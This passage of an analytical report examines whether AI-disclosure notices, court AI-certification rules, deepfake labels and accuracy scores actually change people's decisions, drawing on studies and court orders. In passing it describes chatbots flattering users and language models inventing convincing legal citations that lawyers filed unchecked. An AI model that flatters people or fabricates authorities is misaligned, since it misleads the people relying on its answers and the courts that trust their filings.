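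| Kıyak and colleagues | Warning or none | No, the cases were ambiguous | Changes of diagnosis |
| Denecke and Gabarron | Disclaimer or none | Yes, but only one wrong reply had a disclaimer | Trust, stated intentions |
| Shekar and colleagues | Doctor, AI or both | Yes | Trust, stated intentions |

None of these studies combined a randomly assigned notice, both right and wrong advice, and a record of what people decided. They show that AI labels make people slightly less receptive to good medical advice, but they don't show whether the labels protect people from bad advice.

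Extra caution would not address every problem with medical chatbots. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people tried to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios, using either an AI model or their usual sources. The models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than those using their usual sources. A warning that the AI makes mistakes is unlikely to help people get the right answer from a system that can already give it.

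### When does a notice correct a real mistake?

A notice that only discloses AI involvement can improve a decision if the recipient is wrong about the source and the truth gives them a reason to act differently. People who type a question into ChatGPT already know the source, but they may be wrong about how often it makes mistakes or whether its agreement means they behaved well. The warning about flattery addressed the second of these beliefs. Notices that report accuracy or sources address other beliefs. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that visible inconsistencies in an AI's explanation made people less likely to rely on its wrong answers.

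Patients who receive a message from their clinic are more likely to be wrong about who wrote it. In Cavalier and colleagues' survey, satisfaction was about the same whether the reply named a human author or no author, which suggests that people assume a human wrote it unless they learn otherwise. In Shekar and colleagues' study, people who guessed whether a doctor or AI had written an answer were right about half the time, no better than chance. A notice would tell these readers something they could not work out themselves.

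Whether a notice improves people's decisions depends on what else they infer from it. Suppose a patient reads a message saying that a shadow on her scan is nothing to worry about. If she assumes that her doctor wrote it, she probably also assumes that the doctor looked at the scan. If AI wrote the message and no clinician read it, she is wrong to think that this important check took place. A notice like the one California requires gives her a reason to ask for a human and a way to reach one.

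If the doctor studied the scan and approved the AI's draft, California requires no notice. The patient then isn't told that AI helped, which she may feel she had a right to know. But telling her could make her doubt a conclusion her doctor has checked, since Reis and colleagues found that a doctor's involvement did not reduce people's reluctance to follow AI advice.

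## Have courts' AI certificates reduced fabricated citations?

Since 2023, hundreds of American judges have tried to stop lawyers from citing cases invented by AI by making them declare that they used AI, certify that they checked its work, or do both, but the invented cases have kept appearing. These should be among the easiest AI mistakes to stop. A patient can't easily find out whether her doctor studied a scan, but anyone with access to a legal database can look up a court case in a minute or two.

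### How invented cases reached the courts

In May 2023 a federal court in New York ordered the lawyers suing the airline Avianca to explain why they should not be punished. Six of the cases they had cited appeared to be fake, with fake quotations, and one of the lawyers had used ChatGPT for research. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) explains how this happens. A language model writes by choosing words that are likely to go together. Citations follow a rigid pattern, so the model can produce a convincing one for a case that does not exist.

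The model usually describes famous cases correctly because its training text mentions them so often. The version of ChatGPT available in 2023 consistently linked *Obergefell v. Hodges* to same-sex marriage, for example. But when asked for a Tennessee case about a noisy dog, it cited *Benge v. Williams*, a medical malpractice case from the Texas Supreme Court. Asked for a newspaper article about *Benge*, it described a quarrel between neighbours over barking. It also misdescribed an opinion that Grimm had written as a federal judge.

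*Benge* is a real case, so confirming that it exists would not reveal the mistake. A lawyer would have to read the decision, which takes longer. Court rules differ in whether they require lawyers to do this.

### What the first orders required

Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first order requiring a certificate on 30 May 2023, three days after the *New York Times* reported the Avianca case. Everyone appearing before him had to promise either that AI would draft no part of any filing or that a person would check whatever it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Lawyers signed the certificate when they first appeared in a case, before they had written most of their briefs, so they could file a careless brief months later without seeing it again.

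Three more federal judges followed within ten days, each with different requirements. Michael Baylson, in Pennsylvania, required lawyers to disclose any use of AI "in any way" and to certify that they had verified every citation. Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, required them to name the AI tool and explain how they had used it. He did not ask for a new certificate of accuracy, because he already treated a signature as a statement that the signer had read the cited cases. He later withdrew the disclosure requirement. Stephen Vaden, of the Court of International Trade, required lawyers to identify the passages AI had drafted and to certify that using it had not leaked confidential business information. His order was meant to protect confidentiality, so it could succeed without preventing any invented citations.

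Later rules combine the same few elements. The table shows each in its simplest form.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the lawyer has to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare AI use | Northern District of Texas, local rule | Disclose AI use on the first page of the brief, and identify the AI-drafted parts if the judge asks | An honest lawyer declares AI use but checks nothing |
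| Certify a check of AI output | Fifth Circuit, proposal dropped in 2024 | Tick a box stating either that AI drafted nothing or that a person reviewed all the text it generated | A lawyer ticks the first box wrongly, or copies a bad citation from somewhere else |
| Certify every citation | Florida, since June 2026 | Vouch, by signing, that the cited authorities exist and that the citations are accurate | The case exists but doesn't support the argument |

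Yeary (2026), a lawyer who writes for the *Drug & Device Law* blog, describes the Texas rule, which now applies across Starr's district. The Texas Lawbook reports the wording of the Fifth Circuit's certificate. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the court could have struck the document and punished the signer for a material misrepresentation in the certificate.

The third kind of rule is easier to apply because nobody has to decide what counts as AI. Grossman and colleagues ask whether a lawyer must declare using Grammarly to edit a brief, or using the AI search built into a legal database. Under Florida's rule, the answer makes no difference. The rule also covers a false citation that a lawyer copied from a colleague's old brief, which a certificate limited to AI output would not cover.

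Some courts require both a declaration and a certificate. Chief Judge Scott Palk's *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, for the Western District of Oklahoma, make anyone who uses generative AI name the tool and certify that they checked what it drafted. In Kansas, Shawnee County District Court's *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* requires a first-page notice to the court and the other side, and a certificate that the AI's work was checked. A federal judge in Colorado goes further in a *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025), which requires every filing to state whether AI helped to prepare it and everyone who contributed to the drafting to sign.

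### From local orders to wider rules

At least 300 judges had adopted AI orders or local rules by the end of 2025, according to *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (National Law Review, 2025). Lawyers' duties could differ from one judge to the next. Ryan Walter gives Illinois as an example in *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026). The state's supreme court advised judges not to require disclosure, but the advice was not binding and several judges required disclosure anyway. In the federal court in Chicago, Judge Sharon Coleman banned using AI to draft memoranda. Lawyers often don't know which of these policies will apply until the court assigns them a judge.

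The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, proposed a rule that might have set a more uniform standard, but dropped it after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. In 2026, several other courts adopted broader rules, most of which focused on whether lawyers had checked their work.

New York's rule on lawyers' use of AI, Part 161, came into force on 1 June. It lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it but requires them to review the result carefully, according to a notice from the New York State Unified Court System (2026). In January, a committee advising the state's courts had rejected both bans and disclosure requirements in favour of a certificate "implicit in the act of signing the paper", Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) reported. Pospis Law's *New York Courts' New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial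 Intelligence Technology* (2026) reproduces model wording under which a signature certifies that the signer has carried out the review and that the paper contains no fabricated material.

New York's courts added practical guidance on 26 October. According to the Taiwanese news report *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」* (何, 2026), the courts told lawyers to verify every fact, quotation and claim that AI supplies, using established databases such as Westlaw or LexisNexis, and to keep a written record of how they did so. The record may matter more than the signature, because a lawyer can sign without having checked anything but would have to invent a list of searches to fake the record.

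Florida's rule took effect on 15 June and applies to lawyers and people representing themselves. The state's supreme court wanted it mainly as a "statewide, uniform replacement" for the various orders of Florida's circuit courts, some of which had required disclosure of AI use, according to the National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026). The rule instead requires a certificate that doesn't mention AI. Judges who find a certificate false can reprimand the signer, strike the document, dismiss the case, order payment of the other side's legal fees or impose other penalties.

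The Tenth Circuit, in Denver, became the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule of this kind. It published the rule on 20 November, and its changes take effect on 1 January 2027, according to its *FRAP and Local Rules* page. Lawyers and people without lawyers must certify that a person has verified the authorities and quotations in a filing. They must also confirm that the cited decisions support the argument, according to *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. A lawyer who cited *Benge*, a real case, in a dispute about a dog would fail that test.

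The September draft of the Tenth Circuit's rule applied to filings prepared with AI, and press reports generally describe the final version in the same terms. If those reports are right, the rule requires a thorough certification but applies to fewer filings than Florida's, and someone who conceals AI use can avoid certifying. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that, as a penalty, the court may treat the affected argument as abandoned or dismiss the whole appeal.

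### Why counting cases can't settle the question

Walter reports that, as of early June 2026, U.S. courts and opposing lawyers had caught more than 1,500 instances of AI-invented material in three years. More than 650 came from 2026 alone, or roughly 125 a month, compared with fewer than 30 a month over the previous two and a half years. Walter concludes that disclosure requirements "of all kinds are not working". The National Law Review's 2025 article had drawn a similar conclusion from 716 cases involving lawyers and the roughly 300 orders that had failed to stop them.

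The conclusion doesn't follow, because the number of known cases depends on how many people use AI and how many mistakes somebody notices, as well as on how careful lawyers are. Suppose a court order halves the share of AI-drafted filings that contain an invented case, while AI use triples and opposing lawyers learn to look for fakes. The number of known cases would rise even though the order had made AI-drafted filings more reliable.

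| | Before the order | After the order | Same later year, without the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of these with an invented case | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Filings with an invented case | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Share that someone catches | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Known cases | 6 | 18 | 36 |

In this hypothetical example, known cases of fabricated citations triple even though the certification order works very well. AI use and awareness of the problem have both grown since 2023, and either increase could hide a real benefit from such orders.

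A fall in the count would be just as hard to interpret. Henderson reports that Damien Charlotin, a French data consultant who tracks these cases, found that they decreased worldwide in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Walter's American figures unless cases dropped sharply after June or fell mainly in other countries. Charlotin attributes the decrease to greater awareness and better AI models. Court orders may have raised awareness, but so did newspaper stories about humiliated lawyers, and the models would have improved without the orders. The Tenth Circuit's rule can't have caused any of the decline because it hasn't taken effect yet.

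Comparing courts that have orders with courts that don't would remove some of these problems, but not all. Judges who write an AI order probably care more than most about fake citations and may look harder for them. Opposing lawyers also have more reason to report a fake to a judge who has promised to act on it. Both would make courts with orders look worse. The orders may also improve filings in courts that don't have them. A lawyer who appears before ten judges, three of whom require a certificate, may start checking every brief the same way. The comparison would then show no effect, even though the orders had improved filings in all ten courtrooms.

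The national totals show that certificates haven't eliminated fabricated citations. We can't tell from them whether there would have been more without certificates, because they don't separate courts with orders from courts without them or show how often lawyers declared their AI use.

### Are the existing duties enough?

Grossman and colleagues argue that the orders added nothing to existing rules. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already requires anyone who signs a filing to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their legal claims. Professional rules also require lawyers to be competent and forbid them to make false statements to a court. A lawyer who files an invented case has already broken these rules and may lose the right to practise. Grossman and colleagues doubt that another order would help if that prospect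 doesn't deter carelessness.

Grossman and colleagues also think the orders do harm. Unclear definitions leave lawyers guessing which tools to declare, and a detailed declaration may reveal how a lawyer prepared the case, which the law normally protects. Fear of breaking an order may also discourage lawyers from using tools that would save their clients money. Grossman and colleagues would rather courts warned the public about AI or adopted court-wide rules after consultation. Florida and the Tenth Circuit eventually did something close to the second option.

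Courts reply that the existing duties haven't been enough in practice. Chris Wolpert, the Tenth Circuit's clerk, acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court kept receiving AI-generated material that nobody had checked, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). This shows that the old rules didn't stop the problem, but it doesn't show that a new rule will. To help, a certificate has to change what people do, which it could do in two ways.

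One use of a certificate is to remind filers to check their citations. Deterrence works only on people who know they are taking a risk, and in 2023 many lawyers didn't know that a chatbot could make up a case. A form asking whether a human had checked the citations would have warned them. The reminder is less useful now that most lawyers have heard about invented citations, but people representing themselves may still need it. The law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks court orders on AI, describes a Colorado case from November 2025 in which people without a lawyer filed invented citations and argued that they had acted in good faith. Grossman and colleagues accept that courts may reasonably ask such people to disclose AI help.

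Timing and form probably affect how well the reminder works. Lawyers see a tick-box on each brief while they still have time to look up a case. Starr's certificate came at the start of the lawsuit, and New York's is part of a signature lawyers already have to provide. Someone unaware of Part 161 could make New York's certification without realising it, so it can hardly prompt them to check. Even with a tick-box, lawyers may start ticking it out of habit after many briefs, just as users stop noticing a chatbot's warnings.

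Certificates could also reduce fabricated citations by making punishment easier. Under Rule 11, a judge may have to decide whether a lawyer's inquiry was reasonable in the circumstances. Florida's certificate raises the simpler question of whether the cited case exists. Florida's courts already had various powers to punish false filings, but the state's supreme court wanted to remove any doubt that they applied. Penalties elsewhere have ranged from a warning to fines of nearly $60,000, according to Walter, so more predictable penalties might deter some people. But this argument supports a clear rule against false citations, not a requirement that lawyers disclose AI use.

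### Making invented cases harder to file

A certificate still relies on the signer's word. The National Law Review's 2025 article proposes that lawyers instead link every citation in an electronic filing to an official source or a reputable legal database. An invented case has no page to link to, so a lawyer trying to add the link would discover the mistake before filing. Judges could also open the real cases directly instead of searching for each one. New York's Commercial Division, which handles business disputes, has let its judges require such links since 2020, so the idea is at least workable.

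Links would also make checking faster. If looking up a citation takes two minutes, a clerk needs 80 minutes to check 40 of them. With links, the clerk might need ten minutes to confirm that all the cases exist.

The proposal has gaps, some of them deliberate. The model rule exempts people who represent themselves unless the court decides otherwise, although they file some of the invented cases. It also excuses lawyers who certify that linking would be an undue burden. A link to *Benge* would have worked because the decision is real, but it contains nothing about dogs. The article concedes that lawyers could still misdescribe real cases, as they did before AI.

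Walter proposes requiring lawyers to upload a copy of every case they cite. The court's filing system would compare the copies with the list of citations and reject any filing with a case missing. This would catch a careless lawyer without relying on anyone to click a link. It would work less well against a dishonest or very gullible lawyer, because a chatbot can invent the text of a decision as well as its name. To catch invented text, the system would have to compare each copy with an official database, which would make the copies unnecessary.

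### Do judges and opponents check declared briefs more closely?

A declaration could still help if it identified which parts of a brief to check. The Northern District of Texas lets a judge ask which parts AI prepared, and a clerk could then check those first. Vaden's order invites the other side to ask the court for any relief that the disclosed facts justify. Opponents are well placed to check the brief because they usually read it closely anyway and stand to gain if the judge throws out part of it.

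The orders by Starr, Baylson, Fuentes and Vaden impose requirements on lawyers but don't require judges to act on what they learn. Declarations also become less informative as AI use spreads. If nearly every brief carries one, clerks can't use them to decide which briefs to check first.

Declarations might even direct attention to the wrong briefs. Suppose lawyers file 2,000 briefs, half of them written with help from AI. Careful lawyers declare 600 of these, and six contain an invented case. Less careful lawyers don't declare the other 400, and 20 contain an invented case. A clerk who checked only the declared briefs would find six of the 26 bad ones. The share of bad briefs would be higher among the 1,400 without a declaration (1.4%) than among the 600 with one (1%), because the undeclared group includes the careless lawyers' briefs. A certificate covering every citation avoids sorting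 briefs in this way, though a busy clerk may rely on it and check none of them.

Judges can also miss invented citations in their own work. A trial court's order blocking a Mississippi law against diversity programmes contained AI hallucinations. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that a Fifth Circuit judge asked on appeal whether the panel could be sure the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. A certificate from the lawyers would not have covered that order, because the court wrote it.

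## Who discloses AI use when disclosure costs trust?

Declarations of AI use can help a court clerk find the riskiest briefs only if the lawyers who wrote those briefs make them. Those lawyers have a reason not to, because people who disclose AI use usually lose some of their audience's trust, even if disclosing doesn't change the quality of the work.

### What admitting AI use costs

The main evidence for this loss of trust comes from 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) reports more than 3,000 participants, while the university's article, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), reports more than 5,000. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he or she graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients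 trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

The trust penalty for disclosing AI use appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, according to obhdp's *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, the journal's summary of the paper. It also appeared whether or not people already knew about the AI, so surprise can't fully explain it.

Ober reports that trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. An author who has checked the work carefully therefore can't avoid this loss of trust by saying so.

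Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use, for example by running the work through an AI detector, than when the author disclosed it. Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, found a similar trade-off in an experiment with 1,500 people who read public health messages. When the message disclosed AI use at the start, readers found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but they thought no worse of the institution behind it. When readers learned about the AI use only afterwards, they found the source much less trustworthy. Readers who were never told didn't suspect AI use.

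Whether a consultant benefits from hiding AI use depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose that declaring AI use lowers a client's trust by 18 points, and being found out lowers it by 40. If the chance of being found out is 5%, hiding AI use lowers trust by 2 points on average. The consultant keeps more trust on average by declaring only if that chance is above 45%.

Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, tried to explain why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They analysed written interviews, then ran an experiment with invented scenarios and a replication. People who learned that someone had used AI saw that person's way of working as less typical, then saw them as less committed to the job, and then saw the work as less authentically that person's own. In one of their illustrations, a personnel manager says she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates, and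 her colleagues may feel that she has sidestepped a judgement she was supposed to make herself.

Some of this suspicion is reasonable, because a person who put less effort into a report may also have put less into checking it. But whether AI use is typical has little to do with accuracy, and Schilke and Reimann think the trust penalty for disclosing it may fade as it becomes ordinary.

The penalty for disclosure varies. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) tested 261 readers on six kinds of writing and found the largest losses in emotional and personal messages. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant, whereas Schilke and Reimann found a penalty even among frequent users. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of news readers, concludes that only some AI disclosures reduce trust. In interviews for that study, whether readers checked an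 article's sources seemed to depend more on their interest in the topic than on trust. Most of the other results measure readers' opinions of the author or the text, so they show why authors might hide AI use, but not whether readers would rely on the work more wisely if they knew.

### Why silence doesn't give people away

In theory, a trust penalty needn't stop anyone from disclosing, because buyers may assume the worst about sellers who stay silent.

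Suppose five restaurants have hygiene scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and each can display an inspector's certificate at no cost. If none does, diners assume that each restaurant has the average score of 70. The restaurants with 90 and 80 therefore gain by showing their certificates. The other three average 60, so the restaurant with 70 now gains by showing its certificate too. The last two average 55, so the restaurant with 60 does the same. Only the restaurant with 50 shows no certificate, and diners can infer that its score is the lowest.

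For this to work, diners have to notice when a certificate is missing, and certificates have to be impossible to fake. The second condition fails for AI use. Writers who used no AI would like to say so, but writers who used it can make the same claim, and readers can seldom tell who is lying. Dibia cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-descriptions correctly 50% to 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People who write with AI every day are much better at spotting AI-written non-fiction, so a false claim of human authorship may be less likely to fool them.

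The theory also assumes that disclosing good quality makes a seller look better. Suppose one writer uses no AI, a second uses it and checks everything, and a third uses it and checks nothing. The first two produce equally accurate work. Suppose also that readers give silent writers 80 points of trust and those who declare AI use 65. Both AI users would lose 15 points by declaring, so both stay silent. In the restaurant example, silence became suspicious because the good restaurants disclosed. Here the two accurate writers remain in the silent group, which keeps readers' trust in that group fairly high.

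Readers don't yet seem to suspect everyone who says nothing about AI use. If they began to, staying silent would also reduce trust. Dibia examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books and found that 4.4% accused the book of being written by AI. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI, but below 6% in every other category, from gardening to computer security. Many of the accusations were complaints about dull or formulaic writing, which human authors also produce.

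A mandate could make the theory hold by penalizing people who don't disclose, but only if someone can identify them. According to Schilke and Reimann's results, people who disclose still lose trust under a mandate. Enforcement therefore has to make concealing AI use worse for people than losing trust, and the evidence on what people disclose suggests that it rarely does.

### How often people disclose

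In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August and September 2026, just after the European labelling duties began to apply, to measure how many deepfakes carry a label. They collected 10,722 posts and examined 500 by hand. They had found 400 of those 500 with search words such as "flood" and "war", and judged 43 of the 400 to be deepfakes. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. With so few deepfakes, the true share among similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%.

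The researchers had to recognise the deepfakes by eye. Before settling their disagreements, pairs of coders scored 0.59 to 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They counted a post as generated or manipulated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts in which they saw no clear signs had a platform label. Their count of deepfakes is therefore probably too low, and the labelled share could be too high or too low.

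A second test avoided this problem because the researchers made the AI content themselves. They used ten popular tools to generate 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, then posted them without declaring that they were AI-generated. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Fifteen of the 17 files contained machine-readable marks that free tools could detect, and nobody had tried to hide them. Platforms should find it harder to detect AI content when someone has tried to hide its origin.

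In the larger collection, creators applied only about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, and the platforms added the rest. Earlier audits had found that most labels came from creators. Better detection may explain part of the shift, although the audits used different methods.

None of this measures lawbreaking, since the European rules exempt purely personal posts and don't require platforms to label what others upload. Rijsbosch and colleagues say they did not assess compliance with the law.

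American political campaigns have a stronger motive not to disclose AI use, because a label could spoil an advertisement that depends on viewers believing it. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks election advertising, had identified 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% had no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

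Disclosure became less common as the number of AI advertisements grew. In May, 48% of the 33 that the Wesleyan Media Project had identified carried a disclaimer (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By September, the share had fallen to 31% of 164 (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026), which implies that about 27% of the 131 added in between had one. In the September figures, advertisements without a disclaimer made up 69% of the total but 78% of the spending, so campaigns spent more per advertisement, on average, on those that did not disclose AI use.

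The group finds AI advertisements by searching for disclaimers, following news reports and data from the tracking firm AdImpact, and having staff look for AI visuals. These methods may miss undisclosed advertisements with convincing AI footage, so the real share without disclosure is probably higher than the group's count indicates. Staff may also mistake ordinary special effects for AI, which would make the count too high, and the September release gives no error rate for their judgements.

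Many of the campaigns that did not disclose AI use broke no law. No federal rule requires AI disclaimers on political advertisements. In June, 31 states had laws on election deepfakes, and 28 of those required disclosure, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). These laws often cover only deceptive depictions of candidates, whereas the Wesleyan count includes AI footage of a handshake.

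A legal duty doesn't guarantee disclosure either. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, describes a video from the campaign of Bruce Blakeman, the opponent of New York's governor, Kathy Hochul. It shows AI-generated versions of Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, talking unflatteringly about themselves. Small text named the campaign as the sponsor, but the video didn't mention AI, although New York requires such disclosures. The state's Democratic Party filed a complaint in August, but the video still had no AI disclosure when Goldin wrote about it in late September.

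Newspapers disclose even less often. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that Pangram, an AI detector, flagged about 9% of 186,000 online articles from 1,500 newspapers as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that 96.5% of the authors and 94% of the publishers had not disclosed AI use.

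Some of the flagged articles may be false positives, written by reporters who used no AI and had nothing to disclose. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, about 20 of the 200 flagged articles would be human-written. Of the remaining 180, 173 (96%) would still contain undisclosed AI use, so an error rate of this size would hardly affect the estimate of how rare disclosure is.

A detector can be accurate enough to give a rough estimate of undisclosed AI text but not accurate enough to justify punishing a particular writer. If a journal ran 1,000 human-written manuscripts through a detector with a false-positive rate of about 1%, it would wrongly accuse about ten authors. Accuracy also varies with how someone produced the text, as Dibia warns in discussing a study of 14,419 self-published novels. That study found books with large amounts of apparent AI text near the top of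 Amazon's sales rankings, and none of those books disclosed it.

### What happened when a platform labelled art automatically

If people won't declare AI use, a platform can try to detect it. Du, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery*, studied an online art platform that first required creators to disclose AI use. Later, it began reading the metadata in uploaded files and labelling AI works automatically.

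The disclosure rule initially deterred creators from posting AI work without a label, but evasion increased again once automatic labelling began. Du and colleagues think creators adapted because the detection rules were predictable. Creators who don't know how a platform catches offenders may decide not to risk it, but once they learn that it reads metadata, they can remove the metadata and may then feel safer than before.

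Unlabelled works also attracted more engagement and sales after automatic labelling began. Buyers on the platform preferred human-made art, and they apparently took a missing label as stronger evidence of human authorship than before, which is the implied authenticity effect in actual purchases.

A made-up example shows how this rewards evasion. A platform offers 1,000 works, 400 of them AI-generated. Buyers will pay €100 for a work they know is human-made and €40 for one they know is AI-generated.

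| | Creators label half the AI works | Automatic labels raise this to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| AI works with a label | 200 | 320 |
| AI works without a label | 200 | 80 |
| Human-made share of unlabelled works | 75% | 88% |
| Price of an unlabelled work | €85 | €93 |
| Gain from hiding AI use | €45 | €53 |

Creators gain more by evading AI labels when a platform labels more effectively. Total evasion can still fall if evading becomes difficult enough. On the art platform it evidently didn't fall, perhaps because stripping metadata is so easy. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the social media platforms removed some metadata themselves. Most of the original marks were gone when the researchers downloaded their test posts, so a picture saved from one site could reach the next without them.

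Du and colleagues compared behaviour just before and just after each rule change, so anything else that changed at the same time, such as the release of a popular new image generator, could distort the results. Evasion is also hard to measure, because the most successful evaders look exactly like human artists. The higher sales do show that labelling some pictures can change the value of unlabelled ones, but they don't show that anyone relied on false information about the world, because the buyers were choosing pictures they liked.

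### Does a declaration mark the safer work?

In the example of the court briefs, careful people declare their AI use and careless people hide it, so declared AI work is more reliable than undeclared AI work. Nobody seems to have tested this assumption directly by comparing errors in the two kinds of work.

Even if it is true, declared work may not be safer than undeclared work overall, because most undeclared work may involve no AI. In the office that buys reports, AI wrote a quarter of them, and 5% of those are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. Suppose careful suppliers declare half of the AI reports and careless suppliers hide the other half.

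| Out of 2,000 reports | Number | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, declared | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| AI, not declared | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| No AI | 1,500 | 15 | 1% |
| All reports without a declaration | 1,750 | 35 | 2% |

Hidden AI reports are four times as likely to be wrong as declared ones, but undeclared reports taken together are exactly as reliable as declared ones. A declaration therefore doesn't help staff decide which reports to check, even though AI reports as a whole are still five times as likely to be wrong as reports written without AI. If the careful suppliers brought their error rate below 2%, declared reports would be more reliable than undeclared ones. Staff who checked only declared reports would then be checking the wrong ones, and disclosure would reduce trust in the suppliers who least deserved it.

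The newspaper study offers indirect evidence. Articles flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times as likely to contain hallucinated claims as articles that the detector classed as human-written, and hardly any of these riskier articles carried a disclosure. But the researchers checked articles by 200 authors, and only about seven of them had disclosed AI use, which is far too few to tell whether their articles were any better. AI may not have caused all the extra errors, because the flagged articles came disproportionately from smaller local papers, which may have fewer editors to catch mistakes.

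Rijsbosch and colleagues found that social media platforms labelled AI content more often when it turned up in searches for terms such as "madewithai" than for terms such as "war". This also fits, because someone who fabricates footage of a battle has more reason to remove the marks of AI use than a creator who advertises it. But the platforms' detection systems may take account of AI hashtags, which could also explain the difference. The finding also concerns creators' openness about AI, not their care over facts.

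Schilke and Reimann argue that the penalty encourages concealment and punishes those who comply, even when their work is just as good. That explains why some people stay silent, but it doesn't show that they are careless. A careful professional may be the first to keep quiet, having the most to lose from a damaged reputation. Another may think AI's part in the work was too small to mention. A careless professional may disclose AI use in order to shift the blame for mistakes onto the tool or the reader.

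The European and Californian rules exempt reviewed work, which has the opposite effect on who discloses. Labeled work would be less carefully checked if everyone obeyed, but it could come from more honest publishers if many careless ones hide their AI use. A reader who sees an AI label on a news site can't tell whether the publisher skipped the review or was more candid than its competitors.

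## What would a notice have to say to help its reader?

A reader can't tell from the label "AI-generated" whether a news summary is right. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in an AI label's effect between one-sided and balanced versions of a news article. A more useful notice would give evidence about the item, such as how often similar items are wrong, where its claims come from, or what somebody checked. The staff in the office example needed to know whether a report had more than a 3% chance of error, which they could judge from "5% of these reports contained an error last quarter" but not from "AI wrote this".

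### Accuracy scores in a market for AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accuracy scores help in a "market for lemons", where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. In the experiment, 330 people each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer alone or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, whether the person or the AI gave it. The systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

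Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Some people saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score for each. A low score always meant a bad system, but a third of the bad systems had high scores. These high-scoring bad systems represented products that do well in tests but poorly elsewhere, for example because of biased training data.

| Bad systems in the market | Delegated decisions that went to a bad system, without scores | With scores | If people had picked at random among high scorers | Extra coins per ten decisions with scores |
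|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% | 36.4 |
| 6 of 10 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% | 23.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75% | 8.0 (not significant) |

In the best market, the scores helped people answer just over one more question in ten correctly. They changed which AI systems people chose, but did not significantly change how often people used AI.

The scores helped little in the worst market, where three of the four high scorers were bad. Someone who picked at random among those four would have been right 34% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. People in that market still delegated about a third of their decisions.

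Erlei and colleagues gave another 30 people in the worst market a second score, for the quality of each system's data, which let them identify the good system with certainty. These participants earned 91 coins more per ten decisions than people who saw no scores. Yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although hardly any of them could have expected to beat a system that was right 90% of the time. The researchers suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may explain this.

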